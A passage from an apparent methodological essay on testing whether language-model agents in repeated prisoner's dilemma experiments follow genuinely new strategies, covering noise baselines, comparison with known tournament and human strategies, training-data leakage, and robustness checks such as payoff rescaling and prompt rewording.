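This rules out a constant error rate for this agent but does not establish a new strategy, because defecting in a known last round is an old idea. If the researcher adds "cooperate until the last round, then defect" to the list of known strategies, the departures in the held-out games fall from 105 to 49.

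The same test works for departures that depend on history, with a separate rate after each of the four outcomes of the previous round. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the experimenters added noise to their intended moves. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning that they did not retaliate for the first defection. A lenient player would depart from Tit-for-Tat just after an opponent's first defection but very rarely after mutual cooperation, whereas random slips would not be concentrated after first defections.

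Experimental software can also produce departures from a strategy in only one direction. Han and colleagues' program records unreadable replies as defections, so it can turn cooperation into defection but never the reverse. A careful noise baseline therefore allows different rates for slips towards defection and slips towards cooperation. The program read all 40,000 of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's decisions at the first attempt, so none of them were recorded as defections by default. The study did not keep the records needed to check the other models.

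### From coin flips to free memory-one rules

A candidate can look impressive just because the baseline it is compared with is weak, so the researcher should compare it with several baselines, including stronger ones, and score them all on the same held-out games.

| Baseline | What it assumes | What follows if the candidate predicts better |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Each move is cooperation or defection with equal probability | The play has some regularity |
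| One noisy strategy | All agents follow the same known strategy and slip at a constant rate | That strategy with constant noise is not enough |
| A mixture of noisy strategies | Each agent keeps to one known strategy for a whole game | Differences between agents do not explain the play |
| Switching within a game | Agents can change from one known strategy to another | Occasional changes of strategy do not explain it either |
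| A free memory-one rule | The five cooperation probabilities can take any values | The play depends on more than the previous round |

Coin flipping is a weak baseline. It scores −693 on the hundred held-out games in the example above, far below even the model with a constant error rate. A player tossing coins would exactly match one of the four canonical strategies in at most 4 out of 1,024 ten-round games (0.4 per cent), whereas 40 per cent of agent-games in Han and colleagues' full corpus match at least one.

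A single noisy strategy is a more serious alternative explanation, but it fails whenever the agents differ from each other. A mixture of strategies can explain cases where agents appear to respond to history only because the moves of different agents are pooled. For example, Han and colleagues estimate that the probability of Qwen's agents cooperating is 0.75 higher after their own cooperation than after their own defection. If 42 per cent of agents always cooperated and 58 per cent always defected, apart from the 7.4 per cent noise implied for Qwen, the overall cooperation rate would match Qwen's and the pooled moves would show a difference of 0.72.

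The two groups also have a plausible source in the prompt wording, since Qwen's agents cooperated in 7 per cent of rounds when the prompt called them cooperative and in 80 per cent when it called them selfish. The mixture does not explain why Qwen's agents were slightly less likely to cooperate after their partner had cooperated (by 0.095), because unconditional players paired independently would show no such difference.

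Backhaus and Breitmoser point out in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) that a mixture model, like the classifier, has to assign every player to a strategy on its list, even if nobody used any of them. Clustering players without a list can instead find groups that don't exist. When they simulated 100 people who each tossed a fair coin four times, then clustered those people by their share of heads, every run produced at least three groups, with heads rates of about 15, 50 and 85 per cent. A researcher who estimates each agent's response to a rare situation from four observations could find false "types" in the same way.

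Adding known strategies to the mixture makes it harder for a candidate strategy to outperform, but also makes the mixture more likely to overfit. *Playing Against the Machine* included only the most commonly observed strategies, partly because its games were short and a larger set might fit chance patterns. Scoring on held-out games reduces this risk.

Allowing an agent to switch strategies within a game explains some sequences better than a mixture does. Suppose an agent faces an opponent who always defects and plays C D D D D C C C C C. The nearest canonical strategy, Always Cooperate, misses four rounds. But the agent may have played Tit-for-Tat for five rounds and then changed to Always Cooperate, which requires one switch and no slips. With 5 per cent noise and a 5 per cent chance of switching before each round, the moves are over a thousand times as probable under this explanation as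 under the mixture. The researcher has to estimate the switching rate from other games and hold it fixed, because an agent that could switch freely between Always Cooperate and Always Defect would fit any sequence.

The free memory-one rule is the strongest of these baselines when play depends only on the previous round. Backhaus and Breitmoser compared such rules with known strategies on 145,000 human decisions from 12 experiments. They fitted 1,046 combinations of deterministic strategies with noise, allowing players to switch strategies between games but not within them. Even the best combination for each version of the game fitted significantly worse than a simple mixture of Always Defect and two free memory-one rules.

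Backhaus and Breitmoser also tried a version of the free rules with fixed probabilities of cooperating: 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after only one player cooperated and 0.1 after mutual defection. It fitted significantly better than the best combination of deterministic strategies for inexperienced players and weakly better for experienced ones, so having more parameters to adjust does not alone explain the free rules' better fit. Breitmoser had already described this kind of play as "Semi-Grim" in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity* (2015). A candidate that fits data better than a mixture of noisy textbook strategies may therefore be only a published rule that the mixture left out.

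A candidate that is itself a memory-one rule can't be expected to outperform a well-estimated free memory-one rule, which includes it as a special case, so a tie doesn't count against the candidate. A tie means that five probabilities describe the play, and the researcher still has to check whether anyone has described those probabilities before.

### Related games and repeated tests

Treating every move as an independent observation can exaggerate the evidence in all these comparisons, because the two players in a pair respond to each other and each player's moves in successive rounds are related. Suppose 100 pairs make 2,000 moves, of which 10 per cent are departures. If the moves were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. If the correlation between any two moves in the same pair were 0.3, the 2,000 moves would carry as much information as about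 300 independent ones, and the margin would be 3.4 points.

Resampling whole pairs avoids having to estimate this correlation. The researcher draws pairs at random from the data, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, and recalculates the result. Repeating this many times gives a range of results, and the middle 95 per cent of them form the interval. Han and colleagues used 1,500 such draws for their main intervals. They then repeated the main comparisons by resampling whole sets of ten matched games, one from each payoff scale. In this analysis, the influence of a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent's own last move exceeded that of its partner's by 0.046, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.092. Because the interval comes so close to zero, this is weak evidence, even with 40,000 decisions.

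A permutation test can check whether departures cluster in a particular round. The researcher keeps the number of departures in each game but shuffles the rounds in which they fall, so each game can have its own noise rate. Both players in a pair get the same shuffle, which preserves any link between their departures. In the last-round example, the held-out games contain 105 departures. The agent made 78 of them in the last round, compared with the 10 or 11 that shuffling would put there on average.

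Shuffling models noise imperfectly because the choice of nearest strategy affects where departures appear. If a slip makes an Always Defect player's moves match Tit-for-Tat exactly, the player is classified as Tit-for-Tat and the slip isn't counted as a departure. This can happen only in certain rounds. Running the same test on the simulated games will show whether it gives too many false alarms.

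The significance threshold also depends on the number of tests. A researcher who checks ten rounds and four previous outcomes for each of six models has run 84 tests. Holm's method, which Han and colleagues used for some of their comparisons, compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/84, the next with 0.05/83, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The first threshold is about 0.0006. With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, so a result could only just pass. Testing all 1,024 ten-move sequences would lower the first threshold to 0.05/1,024, and a researcher would need more than 20,000 shuffles for any result to pass.

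A researcher can correct for the whole search, without counting the tests, by comparing the most striking pattern in the real data with the most striking pattern in each simulated corpus. This only works if the researcher repeats on each simulated corpus everything they tried on the real data, including the definitions and thresholds that yielded nothing.

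## Checking whether the strategy is already known

A candidate can predict an agent's moves better than noisy textbook strategies do and still be a known strategy. Somebody may have written the same rule for a tournament decades ago, people may already play that way, or the model's training data may have described it. A researcher has to check all three possibilities before calling the rule an emergent strategy.

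### Tournament programs

In 1980 Robert Axelrod organised a tournament for computer programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and researchers have written many more programs since. Singh used a collection of 240 such programs. To compare a candidate with a collection like this, the researcher computes the rule distance as before but replaces the four canonical strategies with the programs. If a program randomises, the researcher uses the probability it gave to the agent's actual move.

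A long list of programs will contain a close match for almost any short game. Suppose an agent chooses its moves by coin toss for ten rounds, and the 240 programs' moves are independent. The chance that at least one program matches all ten moves is about 21 per cent, and the chance that at least one matches nine or more is about 93 per cent. The true figures are lower because many programs resemble each other, but the researcher should still find the nearest program in one set of games and check whether it also matches in another.

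Several strategies can also fit the same moves equally well. Akata and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds against an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times. These moves match Grim Trigger, but they also match Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, which keeps defecting against a cooperator once it has started. A second game, against an opponent that always defected, distinguishes the two strategies. The table gives the number of defections in ten rounds.

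| Opponent | GPT-4 | Grim Trigger | Tit-for-Tat | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects once, then cooperates | 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Always defects | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

Each game alone leaves two strategies that fit, and only Grim Trigger fits both. This matches what Pal and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

Less familiar programs can be harder to tell apart. Gradual, for example, is one of ten classic strategies entered in the tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025). It answers the opponent's first defection with one defection, the second with two and so on, and cooperates for two rounds after each punishment. If the opponent defects only once, Gradual and Tit-for-Tat make the same moves. If the opponent defects only in rounds 3 and 7 of a ten-round game, they differ only in round 9, when Gradual defects and Tit-for-Tat cooperates.

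A researcher can compare two deterministic programs by checking every case. Before round *t* there are 2ᵗ⁻¹ possible sequences of opponent moves, so a program for a ten-round game must specify 1,023 decisions. Two programs encode the same strategy if they agree on all of them. A single game shows only ten of these decisions, so it helps to choose opponents that play the sequences on which the programs disagree.

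The comparison is easier if the model writes down its whole strategy. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, had ChatGPT-4o describe strategies in words and then rewrite them in Python. They entered some of these strategies in a tournament with 11 well-known programs. Anyone can run such code on any history, including histories that never came up in a game. Many of the strategies contained functions for detecting simple patterns in the opponent's moves, which requires remembering more than one round. But a model may not follow its written strategy when it chooses one move at a time, so a new strategy in the code would not establish that the agent plays in a new way.

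Singh's tournament compared players' scores and general traits, such as how often a player forgives a defection. The language models did about as well as the best classical strategies. The tournament was not designed to test whether a strategy is new, and a player could match Tit-for-Tat on both scores and traits while following a different rule.

Singh also tested how players adapt when the opponent switches strategy mid-game. In the results table, the models took 3.7 rounds on average to recover and people took 5.4, but the introduction says the models adapted more slowly than people. Only ten people took part. The table also lists an average of 4.01 points per round for the models after a switch, although they cooperated in 66.8 per cent of those rounds, which allows at most 3.66 at the stated payoffs. The two figures may cover different rounds. The result is too uncertain to show whether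 models or people adapt faster.

Fast adaptation is not a sign of a new strategy. Tit-for-Tat, a known strategy, starts defecting one round after its opponent switches from always cooperating to always defecting.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares 25 models by having them play against fixed programs, such as Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger, as well as against each other. Each program follows the same rule against every model, so different results against it reflect differences between the models, apart from chance. The study classifies each model by how often it cooperates after the opponent cooperated and how often it cooperates after the opponent defected. These two rates are useful for comparing models but too coarse to identify a rule. For example, against an opponent that cooperates for a while and then defects for good, Tit-for-Tat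 and Grim Trigger both cooperate 100 per cent of the time after cooperation and 0 per cent of the time after defection.

### Human play

A rule that is missing from every library may still be common among people. For instance, researchers identified Semi-Grim by studying people's choices. A researcher should therefore compare a candidate's probabilities both with Semi-Grim's and with the zeros and ones of the textbook strategies.

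People often cooperate more when future rounds are likely, as Akata and colleagues note. If they know the number of rounds, their cooperation declines, typically falling to between 10 and 20 per cent by the last round, according to studies cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

GPT-4 did not adjust its play in the last round or when Akata and colleagues varied the probability that the game would continue. Newer models depart from the human pattern in both directions. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9 per cent of final rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro never did. Last-round cooperation is no more a sign of a new strategy than last-round defection, since Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the last round if its partner cooperated in the previous round.

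We can interpret such differences only if people and models played the same game. The same study compares its models' cooperation rates with an average of about 37 per cent for people in one-shot games. But the models played ten rounds, which gave them a reason to cooperate early on that people in a one-shot game don't have. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether a model is more cooperative than people are.

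Payoffs matter even when every game is a prisoner's dilemma. Let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff for mutual defection and *T* the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Against Grim Trigger, always cooperating earns more than always defecting if the chance of the game ending after each round is below

(*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)

The threshold is 50 per cent with the standard payoffs, 60 per cent with those of Akata and colleagues (8, 5 and 10 points), and 67 per cent with the penalties that Han and colleagues used. If games had a 55 per cent chance of ending after each round, cooperation could be worthwhile in the last two cases but not with the standard payoffs.

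A single sentence in the instructions can matter as much. GPT-4 started cooperating again after a defection when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and the same hint makes people more forgiving. If an experimenter gave the hint only to the people, they would seem naturally more forgiving than the model.

People and models also need to face the same opponents. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people, but all of them played against GPT-4, either with its usual prompt or with an extra one to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Those games show how people respond to GPT-4 but are a poor baseline for how people play with each other, because people may give up on cooperation sooner against an opponent that rarely forgives. A better comparison would give people and models the same scripted opponents, text, payoffs and number of rounds.

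### What selection would favour

Han and colleagues compared their models with an evolutionary baseline, which shows how common each canonical strategy would become if players copied those who did better. They simulated a population of 100 players. In this kind of model, a player compares its payoff with another player's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βλΔ))

Here Δ is how much better the other player did at the original payoffs, λ is the payoff scale and β, set to 0.1, is the strength of selection. If the other player did 10 points better, the probability of copying is about 50 per cent at the smallest scale (λ = 0.01), 73 per cent at λ = 1 and practically 100 per cent at λ = 1,000.

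When payoffs are small, copying is almost random, so all four strategies persist. As payoffs grow, defectors' advantage over cooperators has more effect on which strategy is copied, and Always Defect takes over almost completely. Han and colleagues tried 80 parameter settings, and Always Defect was more common at the largest payoff scale than at the smallest in all of them.

By contrast, the language models' pooled games resembled Always Defect less often as payoffs grew. At scales of 0.25 and above, 26 to 31 per cent of their games did so, compared with 45 to 100 per cent in the simulation. Most of the decline came from GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20, which shifted from defection towards cooperation. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead moved from unconditional cooperation towards play resembling Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift.

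It is unclear why GPT and Grok changed in this way. A preference for cooperation could keep defection below the simulated level. But fractional payoffs are rare in text and may affect a model differently. The story and persona in the prompt also stayed the same while the payoffs grew.

Han and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because different processes produced the two sets of results. In the simulation, strategies spread when players copied successful ones, but in the experiment each model stayed the same and nothing removed agents that did badly. The theory therefore made no prediction about these agents that the results could refute.

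The comparison also provides little evidence about novelty, because the simulation contains only four known strategies and the labels for the models' games come from the same four. A gap between the simulation and the labels might mean that some of these strategies are unusually common or rare, but it can't reveal a fifth one. In the corpus, 94.6 per cent of the Tit-for-Tat labels and 97.1 per cent of the Win-Stay-Lose-Shift labels belong to games that no canonical strategy fits exactly.

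### Text the model has read

Language models were probably trained on a great deal of text about repeated games, so they could be reproducing published strategies or drawing on published results. This is hard to rule out, as a dispute over a different game shows.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a naming game played by language models. Agents from a population were paired, and each chose a name from a short list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. Whole populations settled on one name without central coordination, which the paper calls an emergent convention.

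In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) responded that the models might be reproducing what they had read. They showed 14 models the rules and asked which social science theory the game resembled, what the best move was after a success and how play would converge. Most models recognised a coordination game and said the best move was to repeat the successful choice. Fewer predicted the convergence. Barrie and Törnberg's best argument is that we can't tell from the record whether agents developed a convention or recalled how such games usually go, because both would leave the same record.

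Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend their original work in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* with findings that recall does not easily explain. They point out that small groups of agents committed to a different name overturned established conventions, and that some populations of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned a convention without any committed agents. Agents that stuck with a successful choice would have kept the old name. When asked, every model also assumed that it was playing a single partner. If each pair had held on to its first success, different pairs would have kept different names and the population would not have agreed on one.

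This is good evidence that the populations were not following a script with a known ending. It is weaker evidence about individual agents, because a simple, familiar rule could produce the same reversals. Suppose each agent picks the name that most of its last five partners used. If a tenth of the population is committed to a rival name, only about 1 per cent of the other agents will meet that name in at least three of their last five partners, and the convention survives. If a quarter is committed, about 10 per cent of the others switch at first, which exposes more agents to the rival name, and eventually the whole population adopts it.

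Both sides could therefore be right. The outcome may have depended on who met whom, as Flint Ashery and colleagues argue, while each agent followed a rule it knew from text. Barrie and Törnberg's objection matters more for a claim about a new strategy, because such a claim concerns the individual rule. Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that a model may recognise a game and still respond only to the prompt, but they concede that this is hard to test conclusively.

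A useful test would need games in which recalling a known strategy and reasoning from the payoffs lead to different moves. Renaming the actions is probably not enough. Barrie and Törnberg expect models to recognise the game's structure anyway, and suggest inventing a completely new game.

For the prisoner's dilemma, a researcher could change the wording and the incentives separately. One version might keep the incentives but describe an unfamiliar situation, such as two farms sharing a pump. Another might keep the usual wording but lower the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 points to 2. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn one point less than cooperating, so an agent that still defects in the last round after nine rounds of mutual cooperation may be repeating what it learned about the ordinary game. If a candidate rule appears in the unfamiliar version and changes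 sensibly when the incentives change, recall is less likely to explain it.

The researcher also has to check that the disguise worked, and can do this by asking the model Barrie and Törnberg's questions in a separate conversation. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a related but much larger check, in which models had to infer the purpose of each of 576 studies from the instructions alone. It is worth also testing whether the model understands the unfamiliar payoffs, since a rule might disappear only because the new description was confusing.

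A candidate strategy is not new if a published strategy already prescribes the same moves, whether the model recalled the published strategy or derived it independently. Leakage of published strategies into the training data matters most for claims about how agents came to follow a rule.

### The claim of strategic fingerprints

Payne and Alloui-Cros claim that models from different companies have distinctive and persistent "strategic fingerprints". A fingerprint consists of a model's rates of cooperation after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. One of their tournaments included three older, small language models, a Bayesian program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy and a random player. Each game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round. The models' fingerprints can be set beside two known rules:

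| | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Grim Trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Semi-Grim | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The models differ from each other, but two of them closely match known rules. On average, Gemini's rates differ from Grim Trigger's by 0.10, and GPT-4o Mini's differ from Semi-Grim's by 0.09. Claude's rates are further from Semi-Grim's (0.26), but Claude, like Semi-Grim, cooperated about equally often whichever player had defected alone, so its strategy looks like a more forgiving version of a human pattern. The fingerprints give little reason to think that any of the three models used a new strategy.

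It is also doubtful that the fingerprints persist across tournaments. In another tournament with the same chance of ending, GPT-4o Mini faced mostly classic strategies and cooperated only 15.5 per cent of the time after the opponent alone had defected, compared with 47.3 per cent in the tournament above. Gemini's rate against mostly classic strategies was 3.4 per cent, so the gap between the two models there was smaller than the gap between GPT-4o Mini's own rates in the two tournaments.

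A memory-one rule would have the same rates against any opponent. GPT-4o Mini may have been responding to more than the previous round, or the pooled rates may combine different kinds of play against different opponents. Chance could also have contributed, since Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament in their core design only once.

Some of the rates are based on very few decisions. When games had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o Mini retaliated five times after being exploited. Its reported cooperation rate of 16.7 per cent in that situation implies only six cases. If those cases were independent, the true cooperation rate could be from under 1 per cent to about 64 per cent.

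Introductory game theory can explain Gemini's most dramatic change. Gemini cooperated in 85.2 per cent of its moves when games had a 10 per cent chance of ending, and in 2.2 per cent when the chance was 75 per cent. With the standard payoffs used in these tournaments, 75 per cent is well above the highest chance of ending at which Grim Trigger can sustain cooperation, so a player who had read an introduction to the subject would know to defect.

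Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorisation could not have guided the models much, because random endings and language-model opponents made it hard to know in advance which strategy would win. This is a reasonable argument that the models did not recall results, but they could still have recalled strategies, since a model can use Grim Trigger without knowing how the tournament will turn out. The game was also easy to recognise, because the prompts gave the textbook payoffs and asked for C or D. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that the models sometimes guessed that an opponent was playing Tit-for-Tat.

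## Repeating the result under changed conditions

Even when a candidate strategy can be told apart from noise and from known strategies, the evidence for it still comes from the games in which someone noticed it. To confirm it, a researcher has to predict the agent's moves in new games and then run them, including some under conditions where a wrong rule would predict the wrong moves.

### Fresh games and a registered prediction

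Researchers should first write the candidate strategy as an explicit rule, preferably a short program that takes any history and returns a move or a probability of cooperating. A verbal description such as "punishes defection but eventually forgives" is too vague, because it fits both an agent that resumes cooperating after one round and one that takes six. A program gives one answer for each history, so anyone can run it on the planned games and list the moves it predicts.

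The researcher then registers these predictions in a dated public record before collecting any data. The entry should include the model version, the prompt, the opponents, the number of games, the criteria for excluding a game and the minimum level of agreement the candidate strategy must reach. It should also name the simpler or better-known rule whose moves most resemble the candidate's. The two will make the same move in most rounds of most games, and those rounds provide no evidence for one over the other.

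Running new games costs little. Han and colleagues paid $5.54 for 40,000 decisions by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and $67 for the same number by Grok 4.20. At those prices, 100 games of ten rounds each against a scripted opponent would cost about 14 cents with Gemini and $1.70 with Grok.

### Opponents that separate two rules

Suppose the candidate is Tit-for-Tat and its nearest rival is Grim Trigger. Both start by cooperating, and both defect in the round after the opponent's first defection. They differ only after the opponent cooperates again, when Tit-for-Tat returns to cooperating and Grim Trigger keeps defecting. An opponent that defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2 therefore separates them in round 3, the earliest round possible.

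| Opponent's ten moves | Tit-for-Tat | Grim Trigger | Rounds that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| C C C C C C C C C C | C C C C C C C C C C | C C C C C C C C C C | none |
| D D D D D D D D D D | C D D D D D D D D D | C D D D D D D D D D | none |
| D C D C D C D C D C | C D C D C D C D C D | C D D D D D D D D D | 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| D C C C C C C C C C | C D C C C C C C C C | C D D D D D D D D D | 3 to 10 |

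Playing the agent against an opponent that always defects, or one that always cooperates, does not distinguish Tit-for-Tat from Grim Trigger. Playing it against a copy of itself doesn't either, since two Tit-for-Tat players cooperate for all ten rounds unless one defects by mistake, and so do two Grim Trigger players.

A researcher needs more separating rounds when the noise is higher. At 5 per cent execution noise, two separating rounds in which the agent follows Tit-for-Tat favour it over Grim Trigger by 361 to 1. At 20 per cent, each such round favours it by only 4 to 1, so the researcher needs four to pass 100 to 1. The opponent that defects once provides four by round 6, and the alternating opponent provides four by round 9.

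The opponent has to defect twice to separate Grim Trigger from Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. If it defects in rounds 1 and 4 and cooperates otherwise, Tit-for-Tat cooperates again in round 3, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift cooperates again in round 5, and Grim Trigger never cooperates again.

The researcher should also look at the rounds where Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger predict the same move. Both predict a defection in round 2 against the last opponent in the table, so an agent that cooperates there is following neither. If the agent matches each rule in half of the rounds where their predictions differ, the results for each game will show whether it chose at random or played Tit-for-Tat in half the games and Grim Trigger in the rest.

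A scripted opponent ignores what the agent does. An agent that notices this may start to exploit the opponent, which would look like a failure of the rule. It helps to use several scripts that first defect in different rounds, and at least one opponent that responds to the agent's moves.

### Changes that leave the game the same

New games under the original conditions can show that a pattern was not a fluke. But the pattern may still depend on an incidental detail of the prompt, so the researcher also repeats the test after changes that should make no difference.

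Rescaling the payoffs is the clearest case. It leaves the incentives unchanged, so game theory predicts no change in play, an unusually precise prediction for a behavioural experiment. Han and colleagues limit this prediction to agents that care only about the stated penalties and ignore how the numbers look.

All five models in their main analysis failed the test. The table gives the results in percentage points. The range is a model's highest cooperation rate across the ten scales minus its lowest. The persona effect is the cooperation rate of agents told they are cooperative minus that of agents told they are selfish.

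| Model | Range, all rounds | Range, first move | Range, rounds 2 to 10 | Persona effect, two smallest scales | Persona effect, other scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.1 | 18.0 | 8.8 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.5 | 5.0 | 10.5 | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.0 | 36.7 | 19.4 | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 24.3 | 30.5 | 23.9 | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 63.6 | 76.2 | 62.2 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

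A range can never be negative, so chance alone would produce a range above zero. To account for this, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. Even for Claude, which had the smallest range, only about four of the shuffles gave a range as large as the real one.

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeds 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Claude and Gemini reversed at larger scales and followed the instruction, while Qwen and Grok did the opposite of the instruction at every scale. Han and colleagues suspect that the interrogation story caused this, because a "cooperative" suspect might be cooperating with the police. That is plausible for Qwen and Grok, but it does not explain why a change of units would reverse the behavior of Claude and Gemini. A researcher who found a candidate strategy under one persona and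 one payoff scale would have little reason to expect it under another combination.

An agent making its first move has seen only the prompt, so a difference between scales on that move cannot come from the history of play. The first-move ranges rest on 400 decisions per scale, against 3,600 for the later rounds, so chance widens them more. If agents tossed a fair coin at every scale, ten averages of 400 decisions would still span about 8 points. Qwen's range of 5 points is therefore no evidence of a first-move effect, but the ranges for the other four models are well above 8 points.

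This complicates the use of cooperation rates as a test, because a shift in the opening move can change the whole game while the agent's responses stay the same. Suppose two players each open with cooperation with probability *q* and then copy each other's last move. On average they cooperate in a share *q* of all rounds:

*q*² × 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*) × ½ + (1 − *q*)² × 0 = *q*

If a change of units lowers *q* from 0.9 to 0.4, cooperation falls by 50 percentage points, although both players still copy each other. Only their opening move has changed, but a researcher who looked only at the cooperation rate would conclude that their rule had failed. Scripted opponents avoid this problem because they make the same moves at every scale, so the researcher can test the opening and the responses separately.

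Han and colleagues also ran a smaller control on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in which they printed the same payoffs with three decimal places instead of two. Cooperation changed by about 1 point, compared with almost 10 points when the payoffs were increased tenfold. Decimal formatting is therefore unlikely to explain the scale effect in that model. They suggest a further test that removes the numbers and describes each outcome only by its rank, such as "the best possible outcome".

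Swapping the option labels tests whether an agent is responding to the labels instead of the game. In Han and colleagues' prompts, Option A always meant defection, so an agent that preferred the letter A would look like a defector. If the researcher swaps the labels in half the games, only a preference for a letter will make the agent defect more often under one labeling than the other. At least one known pattern has persisted under this kind of change. Pal and colleagues recount that Akata and colleagues renamed the actions and replaced points with dollars or coins, and GPT-4 still played much like Grim Trigger.

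Rewording is harder to judge, because a new sentence may change the agent's intended goal. Pal and colleagues added single sentences to their prompt. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" moved all five of their models to Always Defect, but this is hardly a failure to repeat the result, since the models were following the new instruction. "Play like a pro" is vague, yet it moved Llama from Generous Tit-for-Tat to Grim Trigger. It also moved Claude Sonnet 4 from Forgiver, which defects only after the other player alone has defected, to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. The other three models barely changed.

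The most awkward case is the added sentence "Maximize your own number of points". It arguably only repeats the original prompt, which already stated that the models' final reward was the total number of points they accumulated, but adding it made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost all the time.

Translating a prompt can accidentally change the game. Han and colleagues reused published prompt templates in five languages, and the Arabic and Chinese versions describe the payoffs as penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. Grok's range over the payoff scales was 86 points in English and 38 in Chinese, and it is unclear how much of that gap comes from the language and how much from the faulty sentence. If a candidate strategy does not reappear in translation, the researcher should first have someone check that the translated prompt still describes the same game.

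### A rule tied to one prompt

A pattern that disappears under an equivalent change may still have been real, because an agent may follow a stable, history-dependent rule under one prompt and a different rule under another. Han and colleagues cite the classic finding that human choices, too, can reverse between logically equivalent descriptions of the same problem. A prompt-specific rule can also matter in practice, because a company may run an agent with the same prompt for months.

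A rule that appears under only one wording of the prompt may be a response to that wording rather than to the game. It seems best to treat such a rule as real but specific to that prompt, and to require more evidence for it there. The researcher should show that the rule predicts new games played with that prompt against several opponents, and then report the conditions under which it no longer holds.

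A claim about a model's strategy has to name the conditions it was tested under. Pal and colleagues' finding is closer to "GPT-4o played Grim Trigger when the prompt showed one previous round and gave no stopping probability" than to "GPT-4o plays Grim Trigger", because GPT-4o's play shifted towards Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as soon as the prompt mentioned a stopping probability. A claim about language models in general would need several models, each analysed separately. In Han and colleagues' data, the five models' curves partly cancel out when pooled, so pooled cooperation varies by only 15 points, even though individual models vary by 25 points on average.

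### Errors that imitate a new strategy

Reversed action coding can make a textbook strategy look unfamiliar. Suppose a researcher records every cooperation as a defection and every defection as a cooperation, for both players. A Win-Stay-Lose-Shift agent will then seem to open with defection, defect after rounds in which both players made the same move, and cooperate after rounds in which their moves differed. None of the four canonical strategies does this, and the pattern would predict new games perfectly as long as the error remained.

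Coding is easy to reverse by mistake when the payoffs are penalties, as in Han and colleagues' study, because larger numbers are worse. Recomputing each player's payoff from the recorded moves checks for this error. Han and colleagues did this and also confirmed that agents did better when their partners cooperated (a correlation of +0.92). Reversed coding would have made that correlation negative. This checks only the records, and an agent may still have misread the payoffs.

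A program that cannot read a reply may also record a move the agent did not choose. Han and colleagues' program records a defection by default in such cases. If long histories make replies harder to read, these defections will cluster in the later rounds and look like a rule the agent is following. The researcher should keep every raw reply, count the default moves by round and by condition, and repeat the analysis without the affected games. A stricter reply format also helps. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, had agents end each reply with a short tag for the chosen action. A program that looks for the tag is less likely to record an option that the agent mentioned only to reject.

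Model versions can change during a study. Four of the six model names that Han and colleagues used include a date, which fixes the version. The two Gemini names do not, so Google could have changed the version behind either one. If that happened halfway through data collection, the corpus would contain two kinds of player, and an analyst might mistake the change for agents switching between two strategies. Han and colleagues assembled their corpus between 2 August and 5 September 2026, but their files do not show when they made each request. Researchers should use dated versions where they exist, save the time of every request, and ask the model the same few test questions at the start and end of data collection.

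In the study's only reported retest, Han and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite again at four payoff scales. Its cooperation rates differed from the first run by 0.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 3.8 points. These differences are small compared with the model's 19-point range, so the scale effect in Gemini is probably not a passing fluctuation. But the retest covers one model and compares only cooperation rates, and two quite different rules can produce the same rate.

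Sampling temperature affects any rule that involves probabilities. The setting controls how strongly the model favours its likeliest words. If an agent answers with a single letter and cooperates with probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* the probability becomes

*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

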